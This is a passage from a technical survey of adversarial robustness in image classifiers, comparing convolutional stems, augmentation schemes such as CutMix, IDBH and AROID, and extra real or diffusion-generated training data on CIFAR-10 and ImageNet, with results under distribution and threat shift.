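| 4×4, step 4 (patch stem) | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7×7, step 4 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7×7, step 2, then 3×3, step 2 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5, step 2, then 3×3, step 2 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, step 2, twice | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Overlap by itself added almost nothing under l2, and neither did spreading the reduction over two layers. Robustness under l2 rose only when the first window got smaller. A large first window would also explain the original ResNet's poor result. But the new stems in these trials started from random weights, and when the group first gave the last two designs proper normal training, the difference between them became negligible. A small first window is also not necessary in a ViT, since on ViT-S a stem of two 7×7 convolutions reached 46.2% under l2, compared with 46.3% for four 3×3 convolutions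 and 37.4% for the patch stem.

For the l-infinity attack, there is better evidence that overlap matters. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave a ResNet-50 a first layer with 4×4 windows and reduced the step from 4 pixels to 3, 2 and 1. Robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD rose from 31.7% to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%. A smaller step also gives the next layers a finer map, so overlap was not the only change. The gain was smaller than that from replacing ReLU with the smooth activation SiLU, which raised the same network's robust accuracy from 30.6% to 34.1% with the original first layers. Peng and colleagues did not test l2 or l1 attacks.

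Studies of normally trained transformers disagree, so they are of little help here. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found that modules for learning fine image detail raised a ViT's clean accuracy but made it easier to attack. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports that a convolutional first layer improved both clean accuracy and robustness in a tiny DeiT, but the evidence for robustness comes mainly from FGSM, a weak one-step attack.

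Singh and colleagues leave open what causes the better transfer. Any good explanation must involve training as well as architecture, because the same patch-stem ConvNeXt-T scores from 28.9% to 45.3% under l2 depending on the recipe.

### Higher resolution at test time

Networks trained on 224×224 images can also classify larger images, which usually improves clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that it also improved robustness, even though the attacker can change more pixel values by the same 4/255. At 256×256, the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B with the stem rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, and its clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9%. ConvNeXt-T with the stem gained 1.3 points at 288×288.

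The gain from higher resolution disappears at larger radii. Under an attack of 8/255, ConvNeXt-B with the stem gained 0.6 points at 256×256 and lost 2.5 at 320×320. Under l2, the gains were marginal when the radius increased in proportion to the image size. Raising the resolution can be an easy way to gain a little l-infinity robustness, but it requires more computation per image, and results at different resolutions should not be ranked together without a note.

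### The stem on changed images

None of these experiments tested out-of-distribution images. OODRobustBench includes three of Singh's architectures both with and without the convolutional stem, which allows a rough comparison. Most of the effective robustness values below are reconstructed from the scores published by Li and colleagues. The reconstructions use the line given earlier for dataset shift, 0.486 × ID − 5.8, and the line 0.557 × ID − 3.6 for threat shift.

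| Model | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.0 | 17.1 | +0.1 | 21.4 | −1.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, CS | 49.5 | 18.0 | −0.3 | 25.3 | +1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 52.4 | 20.1 | +0.4 | 26.1 | +0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CS | 56.2 | 21.8 | +0.3 | 27.9 | +0.2 |
| ViT-B | 48.3 | 20.4 | +2.7 | 26.3 | +2.9 |
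| ViT-B, CS | 54.9 | 21.8 | +0.9 | 29.0 | +2.0 |

The stem improves ConvNeXt-T's effective robustness to unfamiliar attacks but not to unfamiliar images. The threat-shift score rises by 4.0 points, of which higher ordinary robustness predicts 1.4, leaving a gain of 2.6 in effective robustness. Because the score averages six attacks, that gain is more than 15 points summed across them. The l2 attack probably doesn't account for all of it, since the stem added only about 10 points at twice the radius. The stem may therefore also help against some of the colour, distortion or perceptual attacks. Under dataset shift, the score rises by 0.8 points, slightly less than higher ordinary robustness predicts.

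The stem does not improve the effective robustness of the base-sized models under either kind of shift. This agrees with the small l2 and l1 gains that Singh and colleagues measured at that size. The stem versions still have higher raw scores, so they remain the better choice in practice.

These pairs may differ in more than the stem. The stem versions' scores match those of the models that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 or 300 epochs. The plain versions do not closely match any published result, and the plain ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B score almost 2 points below even the 50-epoch models in the paper. If the plain versions were trained for less time, training length explains part of every difference in the table, including ViT-B's drop in effective robustness under dataset shift from +2.7 to +0.9, which would otherwise seem to be caused by the stem.

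The plain ViT-B has unusually high effective robustness. Its warm start used weights from normal training on the standard ImageNet alone, so if Li and colleagues tested the model that the paper describes, extra data does not explain why it does so well on changed pictures.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* found that a coarser first layer helped with such pictures in tests without an attacker, so there was no strong reason to expect a finer one to help. Dividing the image into separate 16×16 patches raised every robustness score by at least 1.2 points, and the Stylized-ImageNet score by as much as 6.6 points.

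## Data augmentation in adversarial training

Heavy augmentation helped some adversarially trained ImageNet networks and made others collapse. On CIFAR-10, several groups had concluded by 2020 that augmentation beyond simple cropping and flipping did not help adversarial training. Later work overturned that conclusion, but mostly with tests on ordinary images.

### Robust overfitting

In normal training, accuracy on test images tends to rise or level off, so training for longer rarely hurts. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarial training. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment on a widened ResNet, with a radius of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then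 fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting.

Robust accuracy peaked and then declined on every dataset tested. When a published ImageNet model was trained further, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%, averaged over the last five epochs, and it varied by several points within those epochs. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves, but it also lowered the peak and did not prevent the decline. Larger networks reached higher peaks, but their robust accuracy also declined.

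Rice and colleagues' remedy was early stopping. They set aside some training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored best. With 1,000 images set aside, the ResNet-18 chosen this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version in the whole run. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of TRADES. On the same architecture and under the same attack, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. TRADES fell to 49.4% when they let it run to the end.

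Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that, for well-separated classes and under conditions on data quality and perturbation radius, some large networks fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still withstand attacks on new images. But the proof constructs these networks directly instead of training them, and ordinary training evidently tends to find different ones.

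### Why augmentation looked useless

Augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, because a network that sees a different version of each picture every time cannot just memorise the pictures. Rice and colleagues tried MixUp and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. Both reduced the decline in robust accuracy. At the end of training, the ResNet-18 had 51.2% robust accuracy with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, below the 53.1% from early stopping with plain cropping and flipping. With early stopping, Cutout and MixUp peaked at 53.3% and 53.7%, at most 0.4 points above the best plain version. The only large improvement came from adding 500,000 extra images, which gave a peak of 59.8%.

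Augmentation strength was hard to tune because weak augmentation did not stop the overfitting, while strong augmentation made the network underfit, so it did poorly even on the training images. The range of strengths that avoids both problems is probably narrower than in normal training because adversarial training already uses much of the network's capacity.

### CutMix with weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation became useful in combination with weight averaging. A network trained this way has two sets of weights. The trainer updates θ as usual, and after each update moves a second set θ′ slightly towards it:

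$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The final classifier uses only the averaged weights θ′. The group set τ to 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs at their batch size of 512. If a network behaves almost linearly over this range, averaging its weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions of many versions of the network.

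This kind of averaging works best when the versions of the network are about equally good but make different mistakes. With plain cropping, overfitting makes the later versions worse, which also worsens the average. CutMix keeps robust accuracy steady late in training. In one CutMix run, three versions of the network had similar robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

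The gains fit this explanation. On a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the usual width), weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.7% to 54.4% with plain cropping and from about 52.5% to 57.5% with CutMix. CutMix therefore beat cropping only when combined with averaging. Averaging over a longer period also kept helping with CutMix, whereas with cropping the best τ was 0.9925, which covers little more than one epoch.

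The combination also improved robust accuracy for other architectures and for the l2 norm. The largest network, a WideResNet-70-16, improved from 57.2% to 60.1%. A ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, while the wide networks improved on both.

The type of augmentation mattered. MixUp with weight averaging beat cropping by only about one percentage point, and worked best when the blended images stayed close to the originals. CutMix and Cutout worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail, which pasting preserves within each patch. In line with this, inverting the colours and reducing the number of colour levels were the most harmful RandAugment operations. Removing these two and Solarize, which inverts only the bright pixels, raised robust accuracy with RandAugment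 from 55.5% to 56.5%.

This ranking does not seem to carry over to ImageNet. In the Swin-S experiment by Liu's group, MixUp contributed most of the gain without weight averaging. Either ImageNet's much larger training set or the different architecture could explain this.

### Hardness, diversity and IDBH

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, set out to get a clear gain without weight averaging. They began by separating two properties of an augmentation. They adapted a measure from *Affinity and Diversity*, a 2020 study of normal training, to define hardness as

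$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on ordinary test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on augmented test images}}$$

for a network trained adversarially without augmentation. If its robust accuracy is 40% on ordinary images and 20% on rotated ones, the rotation has a hardness of 2.

Diversity is the amount of variation at a given hardness. To isolate its effect, Li and Spratling drew each image's transformation from a pool of up to ten with about the same hardness. In another test, they compared a Cutout square that stayed in one place throughout training with one that moved. Greater diversity reduced overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy. Harder augmentation also reduced overfitting, but it lowered clean accuracy and, beyond a certain hardness, robust accuracy too.

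That level depends on the size of the network. The best Cutout square was 20 pixels wide for a ResNet-18 but only 8 for a thin WideResNet-34-1. On the thin network, AutoAugment (a set of transformation sequences that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy) lowered robust accuracy from 45.1% to 42.6%.

Li and Spratling's own scheme, IDBH (Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness), applies up to four steps in sequence, each with its own probability: flipping the image, cropping it, changing its colour or shape, and erasing a rectangle. The cropping step, Cropshift, cuts a set number of rows and columns from the edges and places the rest at a random position on a blank background. The usual method pads the image by four pixels and crops it back to size, so the amount it removes varies by chance. Li and Spratling searched for the probabilities and strengths that gave the best robustness.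 The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Clean, best version | Robust, best version | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 82.5 | 48.2 | 42.5 |
| Cutout | 83.4 | 49.2 | 47.8 |
| CutMix | 82.5 | 49.7 | 48.1 |
| AutoAugment | 83.4 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.7 | 48.8 | 48.6 |
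| IDBH (strong version) | 84.0 | 50.7 | 50.0 |

Without early stopping, IDBH reaches 50.0% and is the only scheme that clearly beats the 48.2% achieved by early stopping. When every scheme uses early stopping, IDBH leads CutMix by only one point. Replacing Cropshift with the usual cropping lowered its result by 0.6 points. On a WideResNet-34-10, IDBH reached 55.8%, compared with 53.4% for plain cropping. Adding weight averaging raised IDBH to 57.7%.

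On the ResNet-18, averaging added only about a point to most schemes, including CutMix. The five-point gain that Rebuffi et al. found with CutMix may therefore require a larger network or their longer, 400-epoch schedule.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) provides some independent support for the role of diversity. It tested RandAugment's operations one at a time on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. Only the contrast operation improved robustness by itself. Solarize and two others clearly harmed robustness when used alone but still helped as part of the full pool. However, Rebuffi's group got better results by removing Solarize and two other operations, so diversity does not make up for every harmful operation.

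*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) addresses the problem of hardness differently, by training on one simply augmented version of each image together with several heavily augmented ones and attacking each version separately. The network gets the added variety while still training on images that resemble the test images.

### Learning the augmentation for each image

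IDBH applies the same probabilities to every image from the first epoch to the last, and finding them took 412 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, replaced the search with a second network, which learns during adversarial training to choose the augmentation for each image. It takes in the image and gives a probability for every operation and strength in the same four steps as IDBH. One goal of its training is to maximise

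$$L_{\mathrm{vul}} - \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{aft}}$$

The first term, vulnerability, measures how much an attack on the augmented image raises the classifier's loss. The second measures how much the augmentation raises the loss of a separate network trained on unaltered images. Together, the two terms favour images that are easy to attack but still recognisable, and λ controls how much the augmentation may change the image. A further term penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, which keeps the choice of augmentations varied.

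For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this took 9 hours. The group reports that AROID outperformed IDBH and the other schemes on every architecture and dataset they tried. Unlike a fixed scheme, AROID can also adjust the hardness of the augmentation as the classifier improves.

Augmentation helps less when the training set is already large. Rebuffi and colleagues repeated their CutMix comparison with 500,000 extra images. CutMix's gain for the WideResNet-70-16 shrank from 2.9 points to 0.7, and the smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored a point lower with CutMix than without it. The extra images were real, but many generated images could well have the same effect.

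### Augmentation under dataset shift and threat shift

OODRobustBench includes a comparison of six augmentations on two CIFAR-10 architectures, using models from Li and Spratling's project. Effective robustness here is relative to the CIFAR-10 line. Here are the figures for WideResNet-34-10:

| Augmentation | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
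|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 52.4 | 31.6 | −0.6 | 26.5 | −2.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 31.0 | −1.8 | 27.0 | −2.7 |
| CutMix | 53.9 | 31.7 | −1.5 | 28.5 | −1.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 54.2 | 32.9 | −0.5 | 28.6 | −1.5 |
| AutoAugment | 55.1 | 32.2 | −1.9 | 29.1 | −1.5 |
| IDBH | 55.6 | 33.0 | −1.4 | 28.6 | −2.2 |

And for ViT-B:

| Augmentation | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
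|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 47.0 | 28.9 | +0.5 | 27.4 | +0.6 |
| Cutout | 49.6 | 30.7 | +0.6 | 29.7 | +1.8 |
| CutMix | 47.5 | 29.9 | +1.3 | 30.5 | +3.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 46.6 | 29.6 | +1.5 | 30.4 | +3.8 |
| AutoAugment | 48.1 | 29.8 | +0.7 | 30.9 | +3.6 |
| IDBH | 51.6 | 32.1 | +0.5 | 30.6 | +1.7 |

On the WideResNet, much of the gain in ID robustness disappears under dataset shift. In the linear fit, robustness under shift rises by about 0.71 points for each point of ID robustness. AutoAugment's ID lead of 2.7 points over random cropping should have become 1.9 points under shift, but it was 0.6. TrivialAugment gained 1.8 points in ID robustness and 1.4 under shift, about what the fit predicts. It matched IDBH under shift, despite trailing it by 1.4 points in ID robustness.

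Li and colleagues conclude that every advanced augmentation except TrivialAugment lowers effective robustness under dataset shift. This is true of the average over the two architectures, but not of ViT-B alone. On ViT-B, no augmentation lowers effective robustness noticeably, and CutMix raises it by 0.7 points. IDBH improves ViT-B's robustness under dataset shift by 3.2 points, as the fitted line predicts from its higher ID robustness, and gives the best raw score. Across both architectures, IDBH is the best or joint best of the six augmentations under dataset shift by raw score.

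Augmentation helps more against unfamiliar attacks. All five schemes raised the threat-shift score on both architectures, and CutMix, TrivialAugment and AutoAugment each raised effective robustness by about 3 points on ViT-B. Each result comes from a single model, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### Why TrivialAugment is the exception

TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen operation to each image at a random strength, and needs no search. In these experiments, Cutout then masked a square of the image. Nothing in this design is specific to adversarial training, and Li and colleagues do not explain why it did better under dataset shift.

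How well the models withstand attacks on shifted images explains part of the difference between TrivialAugment and AutoAugment. Without an attack, the WideResNets trained with the two methods classify similar shares of shifted images correctly, 69.9% with TrivialAugment and 70.1% with AutoAugment. Of the shifted images each model classifies correctly, the TrivialAugment model still classifies 47.2% correctly under attack, compared with 45.9% for the AutoAugment model. On ordinary images, the AutoAugment model retains a slightly higher share of its correct classifications under attack.

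Noise probably accounts for much of that loss, because models trained with AutoAugment or IDBH collapse on noisy images and those trained with TrivialAugment do not. The three noise corruptions make up a tenth of the dataset-shift score. An extra drop of 13 points on each would explain AutoAugment's shortfall relative to random cropping, and 8 points would explain IDBH's. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, since Cutout and CutMix also fall short on the WideResNet and do not collapse on noisy images. These two only remove or replace parts of the picture, whereas TrivialAugment varies colour, contrast and shape, which may prepare a network better for the other corruptions.

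### Collapses under added noise

The largest drop in robust accuracy was in a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra generated images and HAT, a method that aims to improve robustness with less loss of clean accuracy. The model had 60.9% robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Gaussian noise lowered this by 46 points, to about 15%, compared with an average drop of 9 points across models. Impulse noise lowered it by 43 points and shot noise by 38, compared with average drops of 12 and 8.

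These losses can account for the model's entire shortfall under dataset shift. Its score of 35.1% is about 3 points below the fitted line, and its excess losses on the three kinds of noise lower the average score by about 3 points. The model ranked 22nd on ordinary images but 57th in the overall ranking for shifted images and attacks.

Li and colleagues did not identify the cause. Three other published HAT models did not have the problem, including a ResNet-18 that also used generated images, so neither HAT nor generated data is enough to cause it. For AutoAugment and IDBH, they suspect some operation that these two schemes share and the others lack. However, TrivialAugment's standard set contains all of IDBH's colour and shape operations, so how often or how strongly a scheme applies these operations may matter more than which ones it includes.

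Heavy augmentation is not a necessary ingredient either, since Debenedetti's lightly augmented models collapse too.

### What the ImageNet experiments measured

OODRobustBench compares augmentations only on CIFAR-10. Liu's, Debenedetti's and Singh's groups all varied augmentation on ImageNet while keeping the architecture fixed, but in those experiments they attacked only in-distribution images. Their gains of up to 9 points show that augmentation can greatly improve in-distribution robustness on ImageNet, but not how much of the gain remains under distribution shift.

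Liu's heavily augmented Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B have higher effective robustness under dataset shift than Debenedetti's lightly augmented XCiT-L12. The models also differ in architecture and training length, so this comparison gives only a rough indication of the effect of augmentation.

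## Extra training images, real and generated

Adding new images to a training set has improved robustness more than augmentation, which only alters existing images. Rice and colleagues succeeded with extra images, and later groups made similar gains with images from a generator trained only on the original training set. Nearly all of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10.

### Why robustness may need more examples

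Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a toy problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers, formed by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of its class. The two centres are θ\* and −θ\*, where θ\* is a vector whose coordinates are each around 1 in size. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = c·d^(1/4) in every coordinate, where c is a small constant. When d is large, the noise in each coordinate far exceeds the signal, so a learner has to combine many coordinates.

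A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get w, an estimate of θ\*. It classifies a new example x by the sign of w·x. The signal in w·x is about d. After a single training example, the noise is about σ²√d = c²d, which is well below d if c is small, so one example is enough for high clean accuracy.

An l-infinity attacker with radius ε can shift w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. After n examples, with n still small, each coordinate of w is mostly noise of size σ/√n. Leaving out constant factors, the classifier withstands the attack only if

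$$\varepsilon\,d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the square root of the dimension. Random errors in w mostly cancel on an ordinary example, but an attacker can shift every coordinate in the direction where w's error does the most harm. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than ε²√d examples (up to a logarithmic factor), any learning algorithm's robust accuracy is close to chance.

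The result depends on the kind of data. In the second toy problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a learner that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes the perturbation and needs only one example. The theorem makes it plausible that robust learning needs more data, but photographs fit neither model, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 or ImageNet would need.

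### Real images with machine-made labels

Collecting images costs much less than labelling them by hand. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that in the Gaussian toy problem, unlabelled examples can make up for a shortage of labelled ones. A classifier trained there on a few labelled examples is accurate but not robust, and it can label the remaining examples well enough to train a robust classifier.

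They applied the same idea to CIFAR-10, whose pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, picked out 500,000 Tiny Images pictures that resembled the ten classes, and used the classifier to assign them labels, known as pseudo-labels. They then adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on both sets together, using the TRADES loss. This network has 59.8% robust accuracy in the tests by Li and colleagues, compared with 52.6% for the original TRADES network, a slightly deeper WideResNet. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 89.6% compared with 84.9%.

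Pseudo-labels were almost as useful as real ones on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits with a large extra training set labelled by people. Carmon and colleagues replaced the extra set's labels with pseudo-labels, and the gain in robustness was within a point of the gain from the true labels. This is consistent with the TRADES loss, whose second term needs no labels.

The owners of Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures, which gave researchers another reason to look for a substitute.

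### Generating, labelling, filtering and mixing

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the web pictures with artificial ones. Their pipeline for CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 original training images.
2. Generate images and let the classifier label them. The classifier they used is 95.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set.
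3. For the weaker generators, produce five million images and keep the 100,000 in each class that the classifier scores highest. For the others, generate until every class has 100,000.
4. Train the robust classifier on batches that mix real and generated images in a fixed proportion.

If α is the weight on real images and g is the non-robust classifier, the last step solves

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, g(x))\right]$$

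When α is 1, this is the usual adversarial training. The attack applies to generated and real images in the same way.

Generated images don't have to look realistic to help. In their simplest test, Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million blurry images from these distributions. When 80% of each batch was real images, adding the blurry ones raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 0.9 points, compared with a variation of about 0.4 points across ten runs without extra images. When less than half of the batch was real, the blurry images lowered it.

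The group then compared four proper generators. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, and DDPM is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. FID is a standard score for how closely a set of generated pictures resembles real ones, and lower is better. The third column gives the share of generated pictures whose nearest neighbour, in the feature space of another network, is also a generated picture. For an ideal generator, about a third of the nearest neighbours would be generated pictures, a third training images and a third test images.

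| Source of a million extra images | FID | Nearest neighbour also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4 |
| Gaussian fit | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.7 |

StyleGAN2 has the best FID, but DDPM's images gave 2.5 points more robust accuracy than StyleGAN2's. The nearest-neighbour measure correctly ranks all five sources by robust accuracy, which suggests that variety matters as well as realism. A lack of variety may also explain why MixUp did so little for CIFAR-10 networks, since about 90% of MixUp images are closest to a training image.

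Robustness learned from BigGAN images transfers poorly to real images because BigGAN's images vary too little. A network trained only on BigGAN images withstood attacks on about 95% of new BigGAN images but only 43% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained only on DDPM images withstood attacks on 64% of new DDPM images and 58% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A million DDPM images were better training material than the 50,000 real images the generator had learned from.

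Labelling errors did less harm than one might expect. The WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.2% when the group used a labelling classifier that was only 74.5% accurate.

### How a generator can add anything

A generator trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier has no additional data to draw on. In the toy problem, generated examples can't get around the lower bound by Schmidt and colleagues, because it covers every procedure that starts from n examples, including fitting a generator to them and sampling from it. The large benefit of generated images on CIFAR-10 therefore implies that ordinary adversarial training was leaving much of the information in the 50,000 training images unused. The argument about sample size explains the benefit of extra real images better than that of generated ones.

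Gowal and colleagues' explanation rests on three conditions. The labelling classifier must label realistic images correctly. The generator must be very unlikely to produce adversarial examples for that classifier, since these would be mislabelled. The generator must also have some chance of producing an image near any realistic one. These conditions are enough for a network of unlimited capacity, and unrealistic images do it no harm. A real network has to use some of its capacity on unrealistic images, so it benefits from a better generator.

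To test this explanation, the researchers treated BigGAN images as real data and trained networks on a mixture of 99% Gaussian blur and 1% BigGAN images. Once the 1% covered all ten classes, the large WideResNet-70-16 was 17 points more robust than a ResNet-18. The gap was much smaller when BigGAN images made up a high share of the training data. Larger networks can evidently cope with lower-quality training images, as the explanation predicts.

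### From one million images to 50 million

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the general approach but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. EDM can generate an image of a requested class, and that class then serves as the image's label. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack or a similar combination of attacks.

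| Network | Extra images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 91.1 | 63.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 800 | 91.4 | 64.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 2,400 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | – | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
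| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The first two rows use the same network, number of images and number of epochs, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the generator. The better generator added 2.6 points of robust accuracy and 5 points of clean accuracy. The effect of the number of images is harder to isolate because the runs with more images also lasted longer. But doubling the length of training on one million EDM images added only 0.6 points, so much of the further gain to 67.3% probably depended on the new images.

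A WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra real images from Tiny Images reached 65.9% robust accuracy. Training with images generated by DDPM matched that figure, and training with images generated by EDM exceeded it by almost 5 points. Both generators were trained only on CIFAR-10.

### The gain under dataset shift

These results are all for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues also tested shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, comparing three WideResNet-70-16 models, one trained without extra images, one with extra generated images and one with extra real images.

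| Extra images | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 35.9 | +0.30 | 29.4 | −2.18 |
| Generated | 66.2 | 42.8 | +0.74 | 33.7 | −2.13 |
| Real | 66.0 | 42.6 | +0.71 | 34.0 | −1.67 |

Nearly all of the gain under dataset shift comes from higher ID robustness. The line fitted to the CIFAR-10 models, which has a slope of about 0.713, predicts 6.4 of the 6.9 points gained with generated images and 6.3 of the 6.7 gained with real ones. Under threat shift, generated images added 4.3 points, and the threat-shift line predicts 4.2 of them. Real images added 4.6 points, half a point more than predicted.

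Li and colleagues write that extra data improves both robustness and effective robustness. The gain in robustness is clear, but the claim about effective robustness rests on differences of about half a point or less between single models. The table also doesn't compare runs of the same length, because the model with generated images appears to be the network that Gowal's group trained for 2,000 epochs on 100 million images.

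Other models trained with extra data don't show a consistent gain either. The effective robustness values below are reconstructed from the published scores using the same line, 0.713 × ID − 5.2.

| Model | Extra images | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon's WideResNet-28-10 | real | 59.8 | 36.7 | −0.7 |
| Wang and Pang's WideResNet-28-10 | generated, EDM | 67.3 | 42.3 | −0.5 |
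| Wang and Pang's WideResNet-70-16 | generated, EDM | 70.7 | 44.4 | −0.8 |

The model in the last row is the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection on ordinary images, where it leads the DDPM model by 4.5 points. Under dataset shift it leads by only about 1.7 points, about half the 3.2 or so expected from its lead on ordinary images. One possible reason is that its generator, which has a better FID, reproduces the style of CIFAR-10 more faithfully, which helps most on pictures in that style. But with so few models, training length or some other part of the recipe could equally be responsible.

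Extra real images and generated images led to the same robustness under dataset shift. Without an attack, the model trained with real images classified 73.2% of the shifted images correctly, and the model trained with generated images classified 70.7% correctly. Under attack, 58% of the first model's correct answers stayed correct, compared with 60% of the second's. If accuracy without an attack also matters, there is a small reason to prefer real images.

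The test also somewhat favoured real images, because two of the four new collections for CIFAR-10 are fresh samples from Tiny Images, the source of the extra real training images. Together, these two collections count for a quarter of the dataset-shift score. Real images still gained no advantage over generated ones, which makes it less likely that they give special protection against dataset shift.

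### Attacks that extra images do not help against

The threat-shift score is an average over six attacks, so it can hide losses on some of them. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. These included l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, colour shifts (ReColor), small movements of pixels (StAdv), smooth elastic distortions, perceptual attacks, and two attacks on the compressed JPEG form of the image.

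Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are not directly comparable across attacks. The competitiveness ratio adjusts for this by dividing a model's robust accuracy against an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against it, then multiplying by 100. A score of 50 means that the model has half the robust accuracy of that ResNet-18. The reported results are the average ratio over all attacks and the lowest ratio for any attack.

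Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with and without a million DDPM images from Gowal's group, running each setting three times. With the generated images, each batch held 150 original images and 350 generated ones. The average ratio was clearly higher with the extra data, whether the networks were trained against l-infinity, l2 or perceptual attacks. It reached 69.1 for the perceptually trained networks, higher than for any model then on the leaderboard.

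The results were different for the lowest value. For the perceptually trained networks, the group took the worst result over the 20 strengths for each type of attack. Extra images improved this figure for six of the nine types: the three norms, the perceptual attacks and both JPEG attacks. They did not improve it for elastic distortions, and they lowered it significantly for StAdv and ReColor.

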